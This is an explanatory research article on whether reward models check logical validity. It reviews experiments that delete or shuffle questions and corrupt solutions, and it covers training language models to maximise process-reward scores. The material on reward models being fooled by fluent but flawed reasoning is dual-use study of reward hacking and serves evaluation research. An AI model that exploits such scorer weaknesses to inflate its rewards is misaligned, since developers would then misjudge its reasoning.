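# Can Reward Models Verify Logical Validity?

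## What reward models are trained to do, and what checking an argument requires

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's response to a prompt. It takes the prompt and response as input and usually outputs a single number, with higher numbers meant to indicate better responses. Most reward models are themselves language models, with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state into a score. Developers use reward models because they cannot write down a rule for many of the qualities they want, such as helpfulness, but they can collect examples of better and worse responses and fit a model to those.

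Reasoning problems are a harder case. A high score for a worked solution should mean that the conclusion follows from the steps before it, and researchers disagree on whether current models' scores mean this. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models may be better at ranking responses than at verifying logical validity. Assessing that claim requires knowing what reward models are trained to do and what checking validity involves.

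### Selection and training

Reward models have two main uses. One is best-of-N selection, in which a language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this method to GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one ranked highest by their scoring model, which they called a verifier. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a model of 6 billion parameters, performance rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

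Some scoring models only compare two responses at a time, so best-of-N selection with them takes a series of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a procedure in which the candidates are put in random order and the model repeatedly compares the best one so far with the next. The winner after N−1 comparisons is selected.

The other use is training. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is only accurate on responses similar to those it learned from. When developers know the correct answer in advance,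 they can replace the reward model with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the accuracy rules used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

### The losses

A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a human or another model has marked one as better. The standard method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x, it sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at σ(difference of their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the loss

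−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

where r is the score. If both responses have the same score, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the chosen response raises the probability to 0.88 and brings the loss down to 0.13. A lead of 2 points for the rejected response costs 2.13.

An outcome reward model learns from single solutions. Each solution has a label z, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and the label usually comes from the final answer alone. The model outputs a probability p(x, y) that the solution y is correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

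−[ z · log p(x, y) + (1 − z) · log(1 − p(x, y)) ]

A model that gives a solution a 0.9 probability of being correct incurs a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the common implementation, the model predicts this probability after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss compares each prediction with the label for the whole solution. Xu and colleagues focus mainly on reward models that estimate correctness in this way, and much less on preference reward models.

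Developers sometimes pair a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, mark the correct one as "chosen" and train a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert points out that this is still a preference reward model, even though its training data are about correctness.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but papers differ on what the score measures. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it is the probability that the step is correct. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), it is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. These probabilities can differ. A language model may make an error that it nearly always notices and fixes later, so the final answer is still likely to be correct. A correct step may also lead to an approach that is unlikely to solve the problem.

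### Four properties of a solution

"Correct" can refer to at least four properties of a written solution. Take this problem: *Pens come in packs of 6. Maya buys 4 packs and gives 9 of the pens away. How many of them does she have left?*

- The **final answer is correct** if the last line gives 15.
- An inference is **valid** if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so an inference from false premises can be valid.
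- An argument is **sound** if it is valid and its premises are true as well. In a word problem, the problem statement settles which premises are true.
- A solution **answers the question asked** if its conclusion is about the quantity that the question asks for, in this case the pens that remain.

| Written solution | Final answer correct | Inferences valid | Sound | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
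| 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens. 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 packs of 6 make 26 pens. 26 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15 | yes | no | no | yes |
| A pack holds 5 pens and Maya gives 5 away. 4 × 5 = 20. 20 − 5 = 15. Answer: 15 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A pack holds 8 pens. 4 × 8 = 32. 32 − 9 = 23. Answer: 23 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens. Answer: 24 | no | yes | yes | no |

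The solution with 26 pens contains two errors that cancel, because its multiplication is 2 too high and its subtraction is 2 too low. It passes a check of the final answer, although neither step is valid. The solution with packs of 5 also ends in 15, but its arithmetic is correct and its errors are in the facts it starts from.

A sound argument that answers the question always ends in the correct answer, but an unsound one can too, as these two solutions show. The statement of a problem like this one already implies the answer 15, so anyone who looked only at the problem and the last line would have to say that the conclusion follows, whatever stood in between. Checking validity therefore requires checking whether each derived line follows from the lines it relies on. This check is limited without the question, because a reader who sees only the solution can confirm that 20 − 5 is 15 but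 cannot tell that a pack holds 6 pens.

Research on process reward models does not always distinguish truth from validity. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as logically erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. By this definition, the line "4 × 8 = 32" in the pen problem, read as a claim about Maya's pens, is an error because she does not have 32 pens, even though the number follows from the stated pack size. The paper also treats every step after the first error as erroneous, on the grounds that later steps inherit the mistake and their individual correctness is no longer well defined. This convention is reasonable for locating where a solution fails, but it means that a valid step from a false line, such as 32 − 9 = 23, is always labelled erroneous. A model can do well on such labels by detecting false statements, even if it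 has little ability to recognise whether one step follows from another.

### Why ranking is weaker than verifying

A scorer ranks two solutions correctly if it gives the better one a higher score. Verifying a solution means accepting or rejecting it on its own, which in practice requires comparing its score with a threshold. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the scorer to rank solutions but does not determine the threshold.

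The reason is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The constant may be different for each prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and

( r(x, y_chosen) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, y_rejected) + c(x) ) = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

so the loss stays exactly the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is a proxy that comes from comparisons and cannot serve as an absolute measuring device.

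An example with two prompts shows what this means for validity. The scores are invented.

| | Valid solution | Invalid solution | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Prompt B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, so best-of-N selection would return the valid solution each time. But no single score threshold would accept both valid solutions and reject both invalid ones. The threshold must be at most 1.0 to accept the valid solution to prompt A, and the invalid solution to prompt B, which scores 3.0, would then pass too.

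Subtracting 4 from both scores for prompt B changes them to 1.0 and −1.0, so a threshold of zero separates all four solutions. The adjusted model has the same training loss as the original, so the preference data provide no basis for choosing between them.

This does little harm in the two main uses of reward models, which may be why the problem receives limited attention. Best-of-N selection compares responses to one prompt, so the constant doesn't change which response is chosen. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty is also unaffected, at least in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward multiplies all of these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities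 are scaled to add up to one.

When every candidate is bad, best-of-N selection still returns one, and its score doesn't reliably show that it is bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of unacceptable responses accepted more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They propose letting annotators reject all the responses. The rejection option has a fixed score of zero, so the constant is no longer free, and a positive score means that a response is acceptable. They report that this cut false acceptances by 70 per cent. But their experiments cover tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and "acceptable" means acceptable to the annotator, so a bad inference that the annotator overlooks still counts as acceptable.

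The algebra describes the loss, not any particular reward model. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its scores may turn out to be roughly comparable across them. Developers have to measure whether they are, and the usual benchmarks do not measure this. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VerifyBench* that these benchmarks count how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A reward model with the scores in the table above would get full marks on them.

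Reward models have difficulty even ranking responses by correctness. Yan and colleagues also gave reward models pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same reasoning problem, without the reference answer. Four general-purpose models ranked the correct response first in 62 to 70 per cent of the pairs, and two models for mathematics did so in 76 and 78 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The four general-purpose models had scored between 88 and 94 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of preference pairs. Because the models only ranked responses, and "correct" meant agreeing with a reference answer, these results do not measure how well any of the six would accept or reject a single argument.

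### What absolute labels add

An outcome reward model has no free constant, because its score has to match a label of 1 or 0 for each solution separately, so shifting all the scores for one prompt changes the loss. Suppose the numbers for prompt B were an outcome reward model's raw outputs, which the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. The invalid solution, at 3.0, would have a 95 per cent probability of being correct. If its final answer is wrong, its label is 0 and the loss is high, at 3.05, so training pushes the score down. With enough such examples, a score of 0.5 should mean about the same thing for every prompt, at least for problems similar to the training data.

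If the invalid solution happens to end in the right answer, however, as in the example of the 26 pens, its label is 1 and training raises its score. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some solutions in their data reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are labeled correct. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a study of language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, mentions the same defect in its own training data. The more accurately an outcome reward model predicts its labels, the higher it scores such a solution.

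A model can also predict well whether a solution is right without looking at the steps. A model that could solve the pen problem itself would only need to compare its own answer with the last line. A weaker model might pick up on features that tend to go with right answers, such as tidy formatting. Cobbe and colleagues found some evidence that verifiers rely on such features. A large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than a small solution-writing model with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier was often relying on "relatively coarse heuristics". But verifiers that made a prediction after every token eventually did better than those that made only one at the end. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the denser signal encourages a verifier to assess the reasoning throughout. Both experiments measured how many problems the system solved,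 not whether the verifier noticed a faulty step, so neither settles whether verifiers check the reasoning.

Step labels like those in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* penalise the line with 26 pens. A process reward model that predicts eventual success is not guaranteed to penalise it, because its target is again the final answer.

### Three meanings of "causal"

Xu and colleagues conclude by calling for "causality-aware" reward models. Other researchers use similar language for different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

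**Dependence on the question.** Xu and colleagues use "causal" for the relation between a problem and its solution. A reward model that is causal in their sense checks whether the reasoning corresponds to the question, so its score for the pen solution should fall if the question changes to packs of 8. This check is relevant to two of the four properties, soundness and whether the solution answers the question asked. It is not enough to establish validity, because a scorer could compare the numbers in the question with those in the solution without examining any inference.

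**Causes of a preference.** In this sense, a reward model is causal if it rewards the features that make people prefer a response, rather than features that tend to accompany good responses. Length is the standard example of an accompanying feature. If the better responses in the training data are often longer, a preference reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model can then raise its score by padding. A causal reward model would change its score when accuracy changes, but not when only length does. Whether it also responds to validity depends on the people who made the comparisons. If they preferred a confident explanation to a valid one, confidence is a cause of their preference, so a causal reward model would reward it.

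A reasoning chain is the series of steps that a language model writes before its final answer. To test whether the chain influences the answer, a researcher could change "24 pens" to "34 pens" in the chain and let the model continue. If the answer changes from 15 to 25, the model was using the chain. If it stays at 15, the model probably reached the answer some other way. This test examines how the model produced its answer and reveals little about the quality of the argument, because a chain with an invalid step can completely determine the answer and a flawless chain can have no effect on it.

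## The experiment that removed the question from the input

A reward model that checks a solution against a problem should need the problem in its input. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research deleted the problem and found that the scores changed less than when they cut half of the solution. Best-of-N selection also still worked fairly well. They concluded that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that researchers have overstated how much these models use the problem statement.

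### The set-up

The team tested four small reward models, all released in 2024. Two are process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, come from the open-source project RLHFlow, and both are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For the process reward models, the team used the score after the last step as the score of the whole solution.

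The problems came from five collections, all of them mathematical or close to it:

- GSM8K, the grade-school word problems described above
- MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems
- OlympiadBench, which is harder still
- GaoKao-2023-En, English versions of Chinese university entrance questions
- Minerva Math, university-level problems in mathematics and science

Language models wrote several solutions to each problem, with enough randomness in the sampling for the solutions to differ. The team then changed what the reward model received, in six ways:

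- **Question removed.** The reward model gets the solution alone.
- **Question shuffled.** It gets the solution with another problem's question.
- **Numbers altered.** Random values replace the numbers in the question, and the solution stays as it was.
- **First half removed.** The question stays, but the solution loses the first half of its steps.
- **Last half removed.** The solution loses the second half of its steps.
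- **All steps removed.** Only the question and the final answer remain.

They used three measures of the effect. The simplest is the absolute change in score, |r − r\*|, where r is the score with the full input and r\* is the score with the changed input. For this measure, they sampled 32 solutions per question and plotted the distribution of the changes.

Another measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the N candidates before and after the change. When there are no ties, it is

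ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( N(N² − 1) )

where dᵢ is the number of places by which candidate i moved. If the order stays the same, ρ is 1. If two neighbours among four candidates swap places, the squares add up to 2 and ρ falls to 0.8.

The last measure is best-of-N accuracy, which is the share of problems for which the top-scoring candidate has the correct final answer. The team applied this measure to all four reward models, but applied the other two measures only to the Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters.

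### Changes in scores and rankings

Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often had a larger effect than removing the first half, and removing all the steps had the largest effect of any deletion, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Of the three changes to the question, altering the numbers had the largest effect and shuffling had a moderate one. Both effects were clearest on GSM8K.

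The absolute change does not show whether a score rose or fell. A correct solution that drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and an incorrect one that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 both count as a change of 0.7. Xu and colleagues also pooled correct and incorrect solutions, so their plots do not show whether changing the input made the scores less accurate or just different.

The rankings showed a similar pattern. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, removing the question changed the order of the candidates least, for every pool size from 4 to 32. Removing the first half of the steps changed it much more, and shuffling the questions also had a noticeable effect.

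With the question removed, the correlation rose as the pools grew. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that rankings are more consistent in larger pools, but Spearman's coefficient tends to rise with pool size even if the scorer stays the same. For two sets of normally distributed scores with a true correlation of 0.9, its expected value is about 0.78 with 4 candidates and 0.88 with 32.

### Accuracy after selection

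For best-of-N selection with the Skywork models, a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions. For the Llama reward models, the writer was a much weaker general model with 1 billion. The table gives the average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, at the largest N tested for each reward model. The percentage in brackets is the share of the gain from selection that survives the change:

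(accuracy with changed input − accuracy without selection) / (accuracy with full input − accuracy without selection)

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | First half removed | Last half removed | Question shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 (81%) | 65.5 (52%) | 64.6 (10%) | 65.4 (48%) |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 (93%) | 66.4 (67%) | 65.5 (37%) | 64.5 (3%) |
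| Llama outcome, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 (71%) | 32.2 (71%) | 32.6 (75%) | 24.0 (−8%) |
| Llama process, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 (77%) | 30.8 (73%) | 29.7 (60%) | 23.2 (−20%) |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. For Skywork 7B, the scores that Xu and colleagues report on the four benchmarks average 65.5 with the last half of the steps removed, not the published 64.5, and 64.5 with the question shuffled, not 64.7. The first difference matters because the published average would mean that only 3 per cent of the gain remains when the last steps are removed, rather than 37 per cent.

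Xu and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from removing the question as minor for both families of models. For the Skywork models, the drop is only 0.4 and 0.2 points. But selection with these models had added only 2 or 3 points, so there was little gain to lose. The solution writer already got 95.7 per cent of GSM8K right without any selection.

The Llama outcome model is a better test because selection with the full input raised accuracy by 10.4 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, or 29 per cent. At N = 4, the reduction was also 29 per cent, or 2.0 of 7.0 points. On GSM8K alone, removing the question lowered accuracy at N = 8 from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent. These losses are hard to call minor, although most of the gain remained.

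The effect of removing steps also varied. Skywork 1.5B lost 90 per cent of its gain when the last half of the solution was missing, while the Llama outcome model lost only 25 per cent, less than it lost without the question. The Llama result does not fit well with the general claim that reward models depend more on complete solutions than on the question. One possible reason is that a weak solution writer often goes wrong early, so the first half may already show that the solution will fail.

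Shuffling the questions was the most damaging change for both Llama models and eliminated the whole gain. Xu and colleagues' figures show that the 1.5B Skywork model did worse at N = 8 and N = 16 with the last half of the solution removed than with the questions shuffled, although they write that shuffling was the most damaging change for both Skywork models.

The percentages also depend on the "no selection" figure, and the team does not explain how it produced this. If each problem got one randomly sampled solution, the figure shows what random selection would achieve. If the language model instead generated the most probable token at each step, the figure may be higher than random selection would give. The true gains would then be larger than in the table, and so would the shares that survive. The drop from 24.8 to 24.0 with shuffled questions would not mean that selection had become worse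 than chance.

### The case for the conclusion

The best argument for the team's conclusion starts from their definition of an ideal reward, which is the probability that a solution y is correct given the problem x:

r\*(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)

The answer 15 can only be right or wrong in relation to a question. If a model gives a solution nearly the same score with or without the question, the score must come mostly from the solution and can't mainly measure how the solution relates to the question.

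The training data may explain this. It usually pairs a solution with the question it was written for, so the model rarely sees a good solution to the wrong problem. The model can reduce its loss considerably by learning what correct solutions tend to look like, and ignoring the question adds little to that loss. Some of what it learns may have little to do with reasoning. *CoLD* (2025), a study of length bias in process reward models, describes step length as directly influencing the reward, separately from whether the step is logically correct.

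The results with missing steps add to this evidence. Under the definition above, an ideal reward would stay the same when steps are removed, because a correct final answer is still correct without them. But the Skywork model's scores changed most in this condition. Xu and colleagues infer that the models rely on learned patterns of complete reasoning, and worry that such models will fail on unfamiliar problems or solutions with an unfamiliar structure.

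If they are right, a reward model would be especially likely to accept a fluent solution to a misread problem. Such a solution has everything a correct one usually has, and its only fault is that it does not match the question.

### What a perfect checker would do

A solution often restates the problem. A reader who sees "each pack holds 6 pens and Maya buys 4 packs" does not need the question to know the pack size. Deleting the question may therefore remove so little information that even a good checker's scores would hardly change.

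The pen problem, in which Maya buys 4 packs of 6 and gives 9 pens away, shows how this works. Suppose that a language model writes 32 solutions, of three kinds:

- 28 solutions calculate 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 9 = 15, which is correct.
- 3 solutions calculate 4 × 6 = 26 and 26 − 9 = 17, so they contain an arithmetic error.
- 1 solution misreads the pack size as 8 and calculates 4 × 8 = 32 and 32 − 9 = 23.

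A perfect checker would use all the information in the input, along with how common each kind of solution is, to give each solution its probability of being correct.

With the question in place, the checker gives the 28 correct solutions a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0. Without the question, it can still reject the three solutions that claim 4 × 6 is 26, but it can't distinguish the solution that misreads the question from the correct ones. It gives each of these 29 coherent solutions a score of 28/29, or about 0.97, because 28 of them are correct.

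If the question comes from another problem, such as one about the speed of a train, none of the solutions answers it and they all score 0. If the question changes to packs of 8, the 28 solutions that end in 15 become wrong and the one that ends in 23 becomes right.

| Solutions | Full input | Question removed | Question shuffled | Packs of 8 in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 that answer 15 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
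| 3 that answer 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 that answers 23 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average absolute change** | | **0.06** | **0.88** | **0.91** |

The perfect checker only checks solutions against the question, and its scores change least when the question is missing, much more when it is shuffled, and most when its numbers are different. Xu and colleagues found the same order in reward models, but took it as a sign that the models do not really check solutions against the question.

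Selection follows the same pattern. With the full input, the checker picks a correct solution every time. Without the question, it chooses among the 29 coherent solutions and is right 97 per cent of the time. With a shuffled question, every candidate scores 0, so it chooses at random and is right 88 per cent of the time, judged by the original problem. Removing the question therefore preserves 72 per cent of the gain from selection, and shuffling preserves none. The numbers of solutions are invented, so it is a coincidence that this is close to the Llama outcome model's 71 per cent, but the example shows that even a perfect checker can lose this much of the gain when the question is removed.

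The share of the gain that remains without the question also depends heavily on the kinds of errors in the pool. Suppose three of the solutions misread the pack size and only one gets the arithmetic wrong. The checker is just as good as before, but without the question it must now choose among 31 coherent solutions, of which 28 are correct. Only 23 per cent of the gain remains. Best-of-N accuracy without the question therefore reflects how often the solution writer misreads problems, as well as how the reward model works. Xu and colleagues did not separate the two, and did not measure how much of each problem the solutions restated.

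The drop in scores after shuffling is evidence against the simplest version of Xu and colleagues' conclusion, that reward models ignore the question. Such a model would give a solution the same score whichever question came with it. The Llama outcome model selected solutions well with no question, at 32.2 per cent, but no better than the baseline with the wrong question, at 24.0 per cent. So the question does affect its scores when there is one. Xu and colleagues recognise this when they write that the question and the solution must be consistent for selection to work. This is hard to reconcile with their other statement that reward models evaluate the internal consistency of the reasoning and not its relation to the question.

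The result for Skywork 1.5B supports their view more strongly. The model kept 48 per cent of its gain when given the wrong question, whereas a perfect checker would have kept none. But the gain it kept was one percentage point of accuracy, and the 7B model from the same series kept almost none of its gain.

A good checker would also produce some of the results seen when steps are missing. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* points out that a process reward model calculates each score without access to later steps. When the second half of a solution is missing, the last score is therefore an estimate made halfway through. After "4 packs of 6 make 24 pens", success is very likely. If the next line is "24 − 9 = 17", the final score should be close to zero. The large difference between the two scores would be correct because they estimate different things.

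A checker who could solve the pen problem would give the answer 15 the same score with or without its working. The reward model's scores changed a great deal when only the final answer was left, so it was probably not just solving the problem itself and comparing answers. The steps affect the score, but this could be because the model checks them or because it simply rewards their presence. A small model may also be unable to solve an olympiad problem, and would then have little basis for scoring an answer without working.

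### Matching, checking and validity

Even a model that responds correctly to changed questions may only be matching the numbers in the solution with those in the question. Such a model would lower its score for the solution with packs of 8, because 8 does not appear in the problem. It would also lower its score in most cases where the question was shuffled or the numbers were altered. But it could give a high score to a solution that calculates 4 + 6 = 10 and 10 − 9 = 1, since 4, 6 and 9 are all in the question. The experiment can't distinguish this matching from real checking, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses specific values to judge correctness.

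We can learn even less about validity from these results. A scorer that checked only whether each line followed from the earlier ones would be almost unaffected by the loss of the question, because it would reject "4 × 6 = 26" and accept "32 − 9 = 23" either way. A scorer that rewards tidy formatting should also change little, so small changes can't distinguish between the two.

None of the six changes turns a valid step into an invalid one. Removing the first half of a solution comes closest, because it can leave a line such as "24 − 9 = 15" with no explanation of where the 24 came from. But a scorer could react to this gap in the argument without being able to recognise an invalid step.

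To test directly whether a reward model checks logical validity, researchers could keep the question and change one step of a solution so that it no longer follows, leaving the length and style as similar as possible. The invalid version should score lower. To test whether the model checks the question, they could take coherent solutions that misread the problem and see whether their scores fall when the question is put back. Both tests need solutions labeled by type of error, but Xu and colleagues could judge solutions only by their final answers.

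### Sampling error and scope

Many of the differences in the best-of-N results are small enough to be noise. If a system solves a proportion p of n problems, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 85 per cent on MATH500's 500 problems, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. For a score of 39 per cent on Minerva Math, which has 272 problems, it is about 3 points. With the usual test sets, the average over all four benchmarks has a standard error of about 1 point.

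Removing the question lowered the score for Skywork 1.5B by 0.4 points. This comparison is somewhat more precise than the standard error suggests, because both conditions use the same problems and some of the noise cancels out. But Xu and colleagues do not report error bars or results for individual problems, so we cannot tell how much more precise it is. Without the question, 50 per cent of this model's gain remained at N = 4, 89 per cent at N = 8 and 81 per cent at N = 16. These figures vary too much to support a precise estimate.

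Some reward models also selected better solutions when given less information. On Minerva Math, Skywork 7B reached 39.3 per cent with the full input and 41.9 per cent without the question. The Llama outcome model rose from 10.3 to 13.6 per cent when the last half of each solution was missing. These differences amount to seven and nine problems and are most likely due to chance.

The Llama results are clearer. The 10.4-point gain from selection and its disappearance when the questions are shuffled are both far larger than the sampling error. The 6.1-point loss on GSM8K when the question is missing is about 3.5 standard errors, even without allowing for the shared problems. The evidence is therefore strongest where removing the question does noticeable harm. The finding that it does almost no harm rests on the Skywork models, for which selection made little difference.

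Xu and colleagues say their findings hold across multiple architectures, datasets and tasks. But all the tasks are quantitative problems, and the largest reward model has 8 billion parameters. The detailed analysis of scores and rankings covers only one model, which has 1.5 billion. Larger models and the stronger systems that have appeared since may use the question differently. Legal or scientific arguments could give different results, because they often rely on premises that nobody restates.

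The team tested reward models that estimate correctness, which is well defined for reasoning problems, and did not test any trained on human preferences. This was a sensible choice for the experiment, but the results do not necessarily carry over to preference models, which may put more or less weight on the prompt.

### The hedged conclusion and the proposals

The abstract ends with three conclusions. It states without qualification that reward models primarily assess coherence and that the role of problem comprehension is overstated. The third conclusion is that current reward models "may be more effective at ranking responses than verifying logical validity". The "may" is needed because the team measured ranking in two ways but never had a reward model accept or reject single arguments whose validity was known. Their data can show that ranking works under certain conditions, but include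 no verification results to compare it with.

The general idea could still be correct, but the algebra of the preference loss gives it little support here, because the four models learned from correctness labels.

Xu and colleagues finish with a list of directions for future work. They did not build or test any of them:

- **Causality-augmented training** would add counterfactual tasks to the training data, so that a reward model learns which parts of a solution depend on which facts. With the pen problem, a developer might change the pack size and train the model to lower the score of the old solution.
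- **Chain-of-thought awareness** would reward logically structured reasoning in which each step contributes to the solution, as well as a correct final answer.
- **Human-in-the-loop refinement** would use human preferences to penalise superficial pattern matching and help the model separate valid reasoning from plausible errors.
- **Uncertainty-aware reward models** would estimate how confident they are in their assessment of a complex solution.
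- **Deeper reasoning signals** would make the reward depend explicitly on the depth and validity of the reasoning.

The proposal for counterfactual training suggests a concrete procedure, but the pack-size example would teach a model to compare a solution with its question, which it might do just by matching numbers. The proposal for deeper reasoning signals mostly restates the goal because it doesn't explain how to measure validity.

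Rewarding steps that contribute to the answer has also proved harder than the list suggests. *CRoS* (2026) reports that existing rewards of this type led language models to write less informative reasoning or correct themselves less often.

Xu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 20 February 2025 and have not revised it there. It also appears on the website of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with no track or workshop specified. Other researchers have since removed or shuffled questions in their own tests of process reward models, but there is no known direct reply to the paper or replication of its experiments.

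## How process reward models respond to corrupted reasoning and to optimisation

Xu and colleagues changed questions and deleted steps but never put a mistake into a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) inserted false assumptions into solutions and trained a language model to maximise the scores of process reward models. They concluded that these models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The test results for one of their two main models contradict that description, and the training runs are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

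### Eight changes to the input

Tiwari and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which Xu and colleagues had also used, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Skywork's step scores estimate the probability that the solution will succeed, so they used the score after the last step. The Qwen model was trained to locate the first wrong step, so for that model they used the lowest step score.

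The solutions came from ProcessBench, a collection in which human experts marked the first error in each solution. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the altered versions. Four of the changes preserve the meaning of the solution:

- **Rephrasing** uses different words for the same step.
- **Added words** make a step longer without adding content.
- **Removed words** make it shorter.
- **Reordering** moves the parts of a single step around, for example by giving the result before the reason.

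The other four changes alter the meaning, or the relation between solution and question. Three of them also appeared in Xu and colleagues' experiment: question shuffling, question removal and altered numbers in the question. In one example with altered numbers, Jeff's workplace is 8 miles away in the question, but he still walks 3 miles in the solution. The fourth change, which is new, inserts a false assumption into the solution, for example that two unknown numbers are both greater than 20.

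The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.01 (0.03) |
| Added words | −0.03 (0.06) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Removed words | −0.04 (0.07) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Reordering | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.08) |
| Question removal | −0.20 (0.25) | −0.07 (0.15) |
| Question shuffling | −0.20 (0.25) | −0.32 (0.35) |
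| Altered numbers | −0.45 (0.30) | −0.85 (0.25) |
| False assumptions | −0.15 (0.30) | −0.78 (0.35) |

The paper's text conflicts with this table in two places. Tiwari and colleagues write that shuffling reliably lowers Skywork's score, most often by about 0.8, and hardly changes Qwen's. In the table, Qwen's score falls further than Skywork's. Skywork's average drop is 0.20, which would be unlikely if its score usually fell by about 0.8. Skywork also has the same mean and standard deviation for shuffling as for question removal, which may be a copying error.

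On false assumptions, the main text reports that many of Qwen's scores fell by the full 1.0, but a substantial number did not change. A figure caption in the appendix instead states that Qwen misses these assumptions. The average change of −0.78 fits the main text much better. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, Qwen would have caught 78 per cent of the assumptions.

Two features of the method make the models hard to compare. First, a score can't fall by more than its starting value. Qwen's average drop of 0.85 means its original scores averaged at least 0.85, but Skywork's may have been lower, which would have left them less room to fall. Second, GPT-4o confirmed that each alteration had the intended effect, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. If an inserted assumption was harmless and the score rightly stayed the same, no person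 reviewed the pair, and it counted against the reward model.

### The claim about fluency

A scorer that responded only to fluent writing would give the same solution the same score whatever the question. The test with altered numbers changed the question but not the solution, and the scores fell by 0.85 and 0.45, so neither model can be responding only to fluency. Qwen's drop of 0.78 for false assumptions is further evidence against the general claim, because the inserted sentences are as fluent as the rest.

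The results for rephrasing don't support the claim either. GPT-4o's rewritten steps are presumably about as fluent as the originals, so a fluency detector and a good checker should each give both versions similar scores. None of the eight changes makes a correct solution clumsy or ungrammatical, which would be a better test.

The case against Skywork is stronger, because its score drops by only 0.15 on average for a false assumption. But Skywork's target is eventual success. If the later steps ignore the assumption, the final answer is still right, and even a perfect predictor of success would barely change its score. The result still shows that a model with this target is poor at finding unsupported premises.

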